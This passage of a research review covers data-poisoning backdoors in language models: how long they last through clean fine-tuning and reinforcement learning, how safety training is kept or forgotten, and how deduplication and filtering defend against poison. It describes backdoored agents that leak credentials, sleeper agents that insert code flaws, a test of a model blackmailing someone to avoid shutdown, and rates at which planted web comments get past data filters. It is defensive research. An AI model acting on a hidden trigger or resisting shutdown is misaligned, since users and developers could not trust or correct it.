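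Success rates predict survival poorly partly because they cannot exceed 100%. Suppose one backdoor produces the planted response with odds of 999 to 1 and another with odds of 999,999 to 1. In a test with 100 prompts, both will usually score 99% or 100%. If clean training then divides both odds by 3,000, the first backdoor will work 25% of the time and the second 99.7%.

Loss can show such differences when the success rate is near its ceiling and so measures a backdoor's strength poorly. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a backdoored model and found that a stronger backdoor before clean fine-tuning tended to have a higher success rate afterwards.

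The main experiment used coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made each agent issue a command that would leak credentials, and it worked on all 100 triggered test prompts at every size. After 3,000 updates on ordinary software tasks, it worked on 8% of the prompts for the 3-billion-parameter agent, 20% for the 7-billion and 7% for the 30-billion. The success rate rose and fell during those updates. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the rate but did not eliminate the backdoor.

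### Early evidence that backdoors last

Much of the later research responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, including one that made them insert security flaws into code, and then gave them standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models.

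Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of poisoned data. This left open whether poison scattered through a web corpus would last as well. Zhang and colleagues tested that with their models pretrained on 0.1% poison. The clean training consisted of fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted, all except the one for harmful requests:

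- **Gibberish:** Poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their answers were as coherent as those of clean models.
- **Repeating the prompt:** The trigger made models repeat text they had been given, which could expose private instructions. This backdoor was stronger in larger models.
- **Planted opinions:** Models favoured one product over another, or a false factual comparison over the true one, without any trigger.
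- **Harmful requests:** The trigger did not make models consistently less safe than clean ones. It still changed their answers, which often broke down into incoherent text.

The clean data also countered the backdoor for harmful requests more directly than the others, since the safety examples paired harmful requests with safe answers. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full corpus, may not have been capable enough to write coherent answers to such requests. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

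### Agent backdoors after three clean stages

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in command-line agents during pretraining, then put the agents through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The table shows the backdoor's success rates after all three stages for two types of trigger at a poison rate of 0.1%. Success again means at least one hit in 32 tries, and each figure is an average of three runs.

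| Parameters | First trigger type | Second trigger type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers. Allowing 32 tries makes these rates look much higher than the chance of success on a single try. If every try had the same chance *p*, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

For the first trigger, this gives a *p* of about 0.4%, 2.3% and 8% for the three sizes. The true averages are probably somewhat higher, because the agent likely responds to some prompts more readily than others. Hu and colleagues chose the more generous measure because an attacker may get many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

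The backdoor's success rate was low after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use, and it rose when clean fine-tuning taught them that format. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the first trigger worked 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The second trigger's rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. A test of the pretrained model would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk from the finished agent.

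Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor at any stage. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The agents issued the planted command in at most 0.06% of tries on prompts without the trigger.

The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 poisoned documents is much less certain because it comes from a single run with the second trigger, and results varied considerably between runs. One of the three runs behind the 10.5% average reached 20.0%. The rate on the same tasks without the trigger was 0%, so part of the backdoor probably survived, but the 1.4% figure is not enough to establish how survival depends on the number of documents.

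### Planted opinions that faded more in larger models

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how planted text gets past data filters, but it also measures the text's effects on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers pretrained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and then fine-tuned it on clean chat and safety data.

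To measure the planted opinion, they took held-out statements that favoured one competitor, made a second version of each with the names swapped, and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. An unbiased model would give the version favouring the planted side the higher probability about 50% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens added to that share, compared with a clean model of the same size. The last column is the effect after fine-tuning divided by the effect before it.

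| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Poisoning had about the same effect on every model before fine-tuning, but the larger models kept much less of that effect after it. The largest model had also trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, because the poison rate was fixed while the corpora grew with the models.

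Lowering the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.001% changed little about the size of the effect that remained in the largest model after fine-tuning. The effect fell from 19.0 points before fine-tuning to 2.6 after at the higher rate, and from 11.2 to 2.3 at the lower rate. Two other formats for the planted text also left smaller effects in the larger models.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general decline. Each score averages only three pairs of competitors, with 20 held-out statements per pair, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points could easily be chance. The researchers also prompted the fine-tuned models in a standard chat layout, so part of the drop may reflect the change in format instead of forgetting.

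### Why the size trends might differ

The agent backdoor was an action that depended on a trigger, which did not appear in the clean training. The planted opinions had no trigger and could influence any answer about Boeing or Airbus. Ordinary chat data contains many questions, recommendations and comparisons, so it may change how a model expresses preferences even if it never mentions either company.

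This explanation is plausible, but earlier results from Zhang and colleagues weaken it. The opinions they planted in models with up to 7 billion parameters remained after fine-tuning and preference training, and how well they persisted had no clear relationship to model size. If larger models always lost general preferences more easily, those opinions should have persisted less in the larger models.

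The two studies also measured different things. The agent test can detect a weak effect, because a behaviour that occurs in 2% of tries will appear at least once in 32 tries almost half the time. The opinion test detects a change only if it alters which of two statements the model considers more probable. The same weakening could therefore look like survival in the agent study and disappearance in the opinion study. But each study used the same measure for all its models, so this difference alone is unlikely to reverse the trend with model size.

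More importantly, Graf and colleagues measured the planted opinion before and after fine-tuning, whereas the agent study could not do the same for its backdoor. The pretrained models' low success rates do not show how well they had learned the planted rule. The larger models may therefore have kept the rule better, as Hu and colleagues suggest, or they may have learned it better in the first place.

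Finally, the ranges of model sizes overlap only slightly, and the results conflict less where they do. Most of the decline in planted opinions came between 65 million and 709 million parameters. From 709 million to 1.3 billion, the share kept rose at all three poison rates (4% to 14%, 15% to 18% and 14% to 21%). These increases may be noise, but they give no evidence that the decline continues at the sizes where the agent study found growth. The coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested were much larger, and the middle-sized one kept the most.

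The two studies differ in behaviours, measures and training stages, so they cannot establish how survival depends on size. A direct comparison would require planting both a triggered action and an untriggered opinion in the same models, then measuring both before and after the same clean training.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean training changes a backdoor only to the extent that it affects the parameters the backdoor uses. The analysis by Zhan and colleagues uses the same idea as gradient alignment for memorized text: a clean update weakens the backdoor if it goes against the direction that would lower the backdoor's loss, and leaves it almost unchanged if the two directions are at right angles.

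The parts of the network that respond to the trigger are probably not very active when it is absent, so training on clean examples changes them little. Clean training can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because a triggered prompt also contains ordinary text. As the model gets better at responding normally to that text, the normal response becomes more likely relative to the planted one. This may be why the backdoor's success rate in the coding agents fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%, even though their clean training never included the trigger.

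In another experiment, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama 3.1 8B's fine-tuning. The backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, faded to almost nothing after 100,000 harmless examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Clean examples can help a model learn when to show the planted behaviour if they are mixed in with poisoned ones, but if they come afterwards they only strengthen its normal responses.

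Far fewer examples may be enough if they oppose the planted response itself. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German when a prompt contained a trigger. The training data was German questions with English answers, and about 100 examples, none containing the trigger, lowered the trigger's success rate below 30%. Similar training on 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in the Pythia model. However, the researchers chose this data because they knew the planted response was German, and a developer who did not know the planted behaviour could not design such a dataset.

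Reinforcement learning had little effect on what remained of the backdoor in the coding agents. Over 150 steps, the backdoor's success rate went from 8% to 7% in one agent, stayed at 20% in another and went from 7% to 8% in the third. In a second test, the largest agent's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but that is six more prompts out of 100 and could be chance.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards or discourages only what a model does during training. The agents did not issue the planted command on any of the 100 test prompts without the trigger, so they probably never issued it during clean reinforcement learning, and training could not discourage it. But the reinforcement learning was also much shorter than the fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning is always less effective at removing backdoors.

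### Counter-examples that contain the trigger

A more direct approach is to train the model to respond normally when the trigger is present. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this overwrite supervised fine-tuning. For example, if a trigger makes a model insult its user, the developer adds the trigger to ordinary questions and trains the model to answer them properly. Each example trains the model against linking the trigger to the insult.

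An alternative is to train the model to make the planted output less likely. Li and colleagues argue that this can do unnecessary damage, because the output may also contain a useful answer, and lowering the probability of the whole output would teach the model not to give that answer either.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared training on counter-examples with training on the same examples without the trigger. They tested six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. Two backdoors made the model insult the user, two made it refuse ordinary requests, and two made it insert a secret key into code. Before any countermeasure, the backdoors worked about 99% of the time on average.

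Training on clean examples without the trigger lowered the backdoors' average success rate only to 69% in one model and 65% in the other. Adding the trigger to the clean examples lowered the rate to 0–1% for insults and refusals in both models, but the backdoors that affected code still worked 84% to 92% of the time.

The likely reason is that the counter-examples came from a general collection of instructions, while the code backdoors responded to the trigger in programming requests. The models learned to ignore the trigger in ordinary questions but not in programming requests. Counter-examples may therefore need to cover the situations in which a backdoor acts, as well as its trigger. Kim and colleagues did not test whether programming counter-examples would have removed the code backdoors.

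Removing a backdoor can also affect other behaviour. When counter-examples removed the backdoors that caused unwanted refusals, the models gave harmful answers more often, by 12 to 19 percentage points. Kim and colleagues found that the internal activity associated with the backdoors overlapped with that associated with refusing harmful requests. Training a model to stop refusing ordinary questions after a trigger may therefore make it less likely to refuse dangerous ones.

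They also developed a method that edits the parameters directly while trying to preserve normal refusals. It reduced the average success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other, and removed the code backdoors completely. The comparison with counter-examples is not quite fair, because the editing method used programming prompts for the code backdoors. The editing method also requires knowing the trigger.

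In practice, defenders rarely have that information. Li and colleagues attribute this to attackers trying to make triggers hard to notice and to developers who may collect poisoned web text without realizing it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) adds that a backdoored model's ordinary behaviour gives no clue to the trigger, so a tester would have to guess it.

Li and colleagues propose a partial solution for developers who have seen the planted response but do not know what triggers it. The developer first trains an artificial input that makes the model produce the same response, then trains the model to answer normally when that input is present. In their experiments, this training also helped remove the response to the real trigger. The method requires someone to notice at least part of the planted response first, which may not happen until the backdoor has been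 used.

Developers know the trigger if they plant the backdoor themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and test them after all later training. This would measure how well backdoors survive in models far larger than any that researchers have deliberately poisoned during pretraining. However, the survival of a harmless backdoor might not predict the survival of a harmful one that safety training directly opposes.

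## Are rare safety examples retained or forgotten?

A few hundred safety examples can teach a model to refuse most harmful requests, but the model can lose much of this caution in later fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Controlled evidence is more limited here than for backdoors. No known study has varied the number of safety examples separately from the amount of other data, as Souly and colleagues did with poisoned documents. In the pretraining studies, safety text is usually a small share of the corpus but can still amount to millions of documents.

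### How few safety examples are enough?

Developers noticed early that models generalize from a modest number of safe answers. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes collecting only a few thousand written demonstrations before switching to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, reported that a small set of carefully designed examples made models much safer, but too many made them overcautious.

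In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect grows with the number of safety examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set. One automated judge scored answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Another counted unsafe answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

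The researchers compared random examples with a selected set, which contained only refusals of harmful requests and drew equally on each category of harm.

| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks, random | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% | 47% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 39% | 31% |
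| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% | 12% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% | 6% |

Selection helped most between 100 and 250 examples. With 50 examples, neither selection nor random sampling had much effect, and with 500 or more, random sampling did almost as well. According to the abstract, the approach reduced harm by 41% with 0.05% additional data, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

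More safety examples also made the models refuse more harmless questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Going from 500 to 1,000 random examples made the models only slightly safer, lowering the harm score from 0.64 to 0.57.

Despite the paper's title, its main experiment mostly tests learning to refuse, because Llama 2 7B appears to be the version without Meta's safety training. A comparison of two versions of Llama 3 is better evidence about retention. With 100 random safety examples, the version Meta had already trained as an assistant scored 0.83 for harm, compared with 1.80 for the plain version. Some of the earlier safety training therefore probably survived, although the comparison did not include runs without safety examples.

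Pham and colleagues always used 20,000 ordinary examples, so they could not tell whether the number of safety examples or their share mattered. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) varied the share of safety examples among 300,000 fine-tuning conversations from 0% to 60%. Jailbreaks became much less successful as soon as the data contained safety examples, and shares above 5%, or 15,000 conversations, brought only modest further gains. In Pham and colleagues' smaller dataset, most of the gains had come by 500 examples, or 2.5%. Far fewer than 15,000 examples might have been enough in the larger dataset too, so the similar percentages don't establish that the share matters.

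Training on other subjects first can make safety examples more effective. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether a lighter wallet after shopping makes a person healthier, and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 safety examples. On one safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave problematic answers 25% of the time, compared with 38% when trained on the safety examples alone. The researchers attribute this to a general habit of looking beyond a question's surface. But 681 of the trick questions concerned safety, and the researchers did not test training without them. Those questions may explain some of the improvement, since Pham and colleagues got most of theirs from fewer than 681 examples.

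### How little does it take to undo them?

Even fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers can weaken a model's safety training, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which cites earlier work by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with harmful answers can weaken it further.

Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset, and the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2%. A small amount of repetition during later training was therefore enough to maintain the refusals, much as a model retains a fact if it sees the fact again before forgetting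 it.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why safety training can be fragile. The theory splits the change in a model's behaviour during fine-tuning into the effect of the new examples and a rebound caused by earlier training. The rebound is stronger when the alignment examples were narrow, so more varied examples should make safe behaviour more stable. The theory also implies that a corrected model can behave well but still be easy to push back into its old behaviour.

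### Does safety text in pretraining survive post-training?

If safety training at the end is fragile, developers could start it earlier. Several 2026 studies added safety text to pretraining or midtraining (a shorter stage of training on selected documents before fine-tuning). They then tested whether its effects survived post-training (the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning).

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. In the test, the models chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

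The effect survived fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, followed by preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the added documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. However, these documents were not rare in absolute terms, because the researchers generated about 2,800 for each scenario in the main test.

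Larger models have given mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same collection of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on 230,000 about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training with no safety examples. Their scores on Tice and colleagues' questions still fell in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents mostly scored about the same, and when the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

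Two months later, Anthropic reported a more lasting effect in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The training used documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and stories about admirable AI characters. It reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario where an AI system could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. In a separate experiment, improvements from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

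The later training may explain why the two companies' results differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning included tasks that target harmlessness, which could reinforce what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI's used mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, which did not directly reinforce that learning. The documents and tests also differed, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

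The content of the examples can matter more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations similar to the test, which lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A third dataset, in which the assistant advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas, matched the best version of the test-like examples with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. Counts of safety examples are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the examples teach the lesson in the same way.

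### Can 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens?

Midtraining can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents describing different rules of behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well the effect of training on documents lasts when a few later examples conflict with them. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.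 When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The opposite experiment had a weaker effect. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 charter-following examples lowered that to 46%.

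The comparison of 164 examples with 190 million tokens makes the midtraining look weaker than it was. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that showed which motive should take priority. They were also in the same format as the test, unlike the midtraining documents. Still, a real fine-tuning dataset could contain a similarly small group of examples that conflict with a developer's intentions, and ordinary conversation might not reveal the effect, since the altered model in this experiment described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

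Models learned rules less well when the rules appeared only in midtraining than when later examples demonstrated them. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and the model learned those five whether or not it had trained on the charter documents. For the other two, training on the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53%. A second model, with 27 billion parameters, improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses instead of demonstrating them.

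Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language with unusual rules and demonstrated only half of them in fine-tuning. The models became better at following the demonstrated rules but worse at the others. An unusual harmful request presents a similar situation when a model has read the relevant principle but later trains only on more common cases. The researchers ran most settings only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

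### Is early or late safety text better?

The best time to introduce safety text seems to depend on the behaviour. Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and annotated about 10% of the documents with short first-person comments on their ethics. These comments made up 0.55% of the training tokens. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end, so the amount of added text was equal.

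After identical post-training, the model with early comments followed its written principles more closely and chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. The model with late comments resisted jailbreaks at least as well. The chemistry fine-tuning then weakened both kinds of behaviour. The model with early comments kept its advantage on principles and dilemmas, but neither model kept its resistance to jailbreaks.

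To test whether what the model learned in pretraining could survive without reinforcement, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle. The model with early comments still cited the missing principles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without the comments never cited them.

Tice and colleagues found less benefit from starting early. After post-training, their model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when documents were added throughout training, and 15.2% when about a tenth as many were added, all in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning. Their test questions were similar to the documents, whereas Minder and colleagues found the largest benefit from early text on dilemmas unlike anything in training. The advantage on those dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens. Early text may therefore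 matter more for broad generalization and longer training, though neither team repeated its pretraining runs to check whether the differences were due to chance.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was introduced in a 600-billion-token pretraining run. The data included harmful text rewritten with explanations of the danger, and requests paired with refusals. With ordinary text generation, models were safest when the safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining rather than at the start. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, introducing it at about 20% worked best. Starting earlier also meant training on more safety text, so timing and amount changed together. But amount alone cannot explain the results, because the model trained on the most safety text was not consistently the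 safest.

Very frequent safety text can make refusals more durable. Li, Tang and colleagues added a "safe" or "unsafe" label after every passage of up to about 100 words, and continued the labels in fine-tuning. In a simulated medical world, a model whose pretraining text was filtered to remove harmful content complied with 43.2% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. A model trained with both filtering and labels complied with 2.2%. They also found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on real text, resisted harmful and harmless fine-tuning better with the labels. Because the labels followed every passage, these results are little evidence of how a model retains a rare refusal.

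### Why might backdoors last longer than refusals?

Some backdoors last through several stages of clean training, while training on 60,000 chemistry examples severely weakened refusals. One hypothesis is that later data rarely affects a backdoor because its trigger is rare, but constantly affects a safety behaviour because it has to cover many kinds of prompts.

The chemistry examples presumably contained few harmful requests, so they probably did not directly teach the models to answer them. But harmful requests share most of their language with ordinary ones, and almost every fine-tuning example trains a model to answer, which could make it more likely to answer any request, including a harmful one. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples helped, which fits this explanation, since they show the model which requests it should still refuse.

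Other evidence fits less well. Clean fine-tuning without the trigger greatly weakened the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, and it almost removed Llama's backdoor for harmful requests. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* also suggests the opposite, at least for alignment training, because it predicts that behaviour learned from narrow examples is less stable.

The stage of training at which a model learns a behaviour could determine whether the behaviour lasts. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. Developers usually add refusals after pretraining, while some of the most durable backdoors came from poisoned pretraining data. This would explain why the backdoor planted in Llama during fine-tuning faded, and why values from early pretraining lasted better than refusals. It does not explain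 why early comments gave no lasting protection against jailbreaks.

The scoring rules may also exaggerate the contrast. Hu and colleagues counted their agent backdoor as working if it succeeded once in 32 tries. Minder and colleagues generally counted a jailbreak as successful if any of five answers was harmful. Both rules make unwanted behaviour look persistent and wanted behaviour look fragile. If every answer had the same chance of being harmful, a jailbreak success rate of 20% to 60% under the five-answer rule would mean only about 4% to 17% of answers were harmful.

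### A matched test

Testing the hypothesis requires separating whether a behaviour is wanted from how many prompts it covers. Researchers could train copies of one model on four harmless stand-ins:

| | Depends on a rare cue | Covers many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted** | Refuse requests that mention one invented chemical | Refuse requests for dangerous substances in general |
| **Unwanted** | Answer in German after one rare string | Answer in German whenever the subject is food |

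Each behaviour would have the same number of distinct examples, similar variety in wording and subject, the same number of epochs, and the same position in training. Some copies of the model could train once on 250 examples and others ten times on 25, to separate the effects of variety and repetition. Researchers would also need to match how strongly each model had learned its behaviour before clean training, measured by the probability of the response instead of the success rate.

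All the copies would then train on the same clean data, and tests during training would allow one attempt per prompt. Separate runs could add ordinary questions about food and chemicals to see whether related text speeds up forgetting. If the hypothesis is right, the two behaviours tied to rare cues should last about equally well, and the two broad ones should fade faster. If both refusals fade faster than both German responses, the cause is more likely to be something about refusing, such as its conflict with a general tendency to answer. Repeating the experiment with the examples in pretraining instead of fine-tuning would show how much of the difference depends on the stage of training.

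## What does this mean for choosing and cleaning training data?

Cleaning methods that work well against verbatim memorization do much less against backdoors. Removing duplicates and limiting epochs reduce how many times a model trains on a private passage, and adding clean text helps the model forget it. But a backdoor can come from a few hundred documents that differ from one another and appear once each. The main defence is to keep such documents out of the training data, though no known method reliably finds all of them in a web-sized corpus.

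### Deduplication

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built two tools for finding duplicates. One finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word more than once. It joins the dataset into one string, lists the text that follows each position, and sorts the list alphabetically, which puts repeated passages next to each other.

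The other tool finds near-copies of whole documents. It measures how many five-token sequences two documents share:

*s* = (sequences in both documents) / (sequences in either document)

Comparing every pair would take too long, so the tool estimates *s* from short summaries of the documents. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, the chance that it selects a pair for closer comparison is

1 − (1 − *s*^20)^450

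The chance is about 99.5% when *s* is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7, and 0.04% when it is 0.5. The tool then treats the pair as duplicates if changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one document into the other.

The researchers applied both tools to C4, the cleaned collection of web pages. Its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence still occurred 61,036 times. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

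| Training data | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-copies removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch but only 6 to 9 after two, perhaps because the second epoch repeated every remaining document. The team trained only one model of this size on each dataset, so part of the change could be chance. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting text in general.

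Developers now commonly use similar tools. *The mosaic memory of large language models* lists GPT-3 and Gopher among the models whose developers removed near-copies. But the tools miss some copies, as Carlini and colleagues suspected when they tested these C4 models.

Deduplication also misses paraphrases, because they share few five-token sequences with the original. It misses poisoned documents that have only a trigger in common, because their similarity is close to zero and a typical trigger is much shorter than 50 tokens. Deduplication can therefore remove repeated copies of one poisoned document, but not a varied set of poisoned documents.

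A search for shared words or phrases can find such a set if the set makes up enough of the data. Wang and colleagues, who describe backdoors as memorization of an element, tested this on text classifiers. Their method lists every element (a word, phrase, sentence structure or style) that occurs in more than 0.5% of the training examples, then adds each one to other texts. If an element changes the classifier's answer to one particular label at least 85% of the time, the method removes the training examples that contain it. This lowered the average attack success rate from 93% to 11%, close to the 10% for classifiers trained on perfectly cleaned data.

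The lowest poison rate tested was 0.85%. In a pretraining corpus, 250 poisoned documents are a far smaller share, and a search with a threshold low enough to include their trigger would also list so many ordinary words and phrases that testing each one would be impractical.

### Epoch limits and repeated sources

Fewer epochs mean fewer exposures to everything in a dataset, including private records and poisoned documents. Upweighting a favoured source repeats its documents, which adds exposures to any private or poisoned ones among them. Under the Olmo 3 recipe, a planted document with a high enough quality rating would get seven exposures instead of one.

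Limiting epochs does not reduce the number of distinct poisoned documents, and replacing repetition with fresh text may increase it. Suppose one web document in a million is poisoned. Four epochs on 100 million documents expose the model to 100 poisoned documents four times each, while one epoch on 400 million exposes it to 400 poisoned documents once each. Fresh text is better for privacy because the model trains on each record only once, but it may increase the risk of backdoors because repeated examples do not reliably substitute for distinct ones. The safest sources to repeat are therefore those that outsiders cannot easily edit.

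In fine-tuning, many epochs can be useful, and the datasets are sometimes small enough to check by hand. People could read all 400 examples that Kopiczko and colleagues repeated for 128 epochs.

### Ordering and dilution

Placing private text early in training and adding more clean text both reduced memorization in the Hubble models. Developers can therefore put sources with a lot of personal information early and keep them out of later stages. This may not work as well for larger models, because they forget more slowly and the timing runs used models with only 1 billion parameters.

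Neither approach is reliable against backdoors. Developers do not know which documents are poisoned, so they can only move whole sources. Later clean training removes some backdoors but not others. Extra clean data often makes little difference, and in *Homeopathic Learning* it made some backdoors stronger.

### Filtering

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. Suppose outsiders plant 10,000 documents in a corpus of 1 billion, a poison rate of 0.001%. A filter with 99% recall removes 9,900 of them and lowers the rate to 0.00001%. That looks negligible, but 100 poisoned documents remain, and the number of exposures is

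exposures = planted documents × (1 − recall) × epochs

| Recall | Documents left | Exposures in 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 400 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 40 |

Nobody knows whether 400 exposures to 100 documents have the same effect as 400 distinct documents. When each document appeared once, the gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so a model trained on data filtered with 99% recall might or might not learn the backdoor.

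A filter with high recall usually removes some clean documents too. If the filter removes 1% of clean documents, it discards about 10 million of them to catch 9,900 poisoned ones. Losing 1% of ordinary web text does little harm, so the filter can still be worthwhile unless the losses are concentrated in rare and useful material.

Developers can estimate the filter's recall by adding harmless test documents to the data and counting how many it misses. If it catches all of 1,000 test documents, the true miss rate is probably below 0.3% (with no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests). At that limit, about 30 of the 10,000 planted documents could remain. The estimate holds only if the real poison resembles the test documents.

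### Planted comments in a web data pipeline

The many filters in ordinary data pipelines are meant to remove low-quality text, not poison. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted web comments would pass through the filters used for Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the Olmo 3 models. They used archived pages, not live websites, replacing existing comments with test text and processing the pages as a developer would.

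| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
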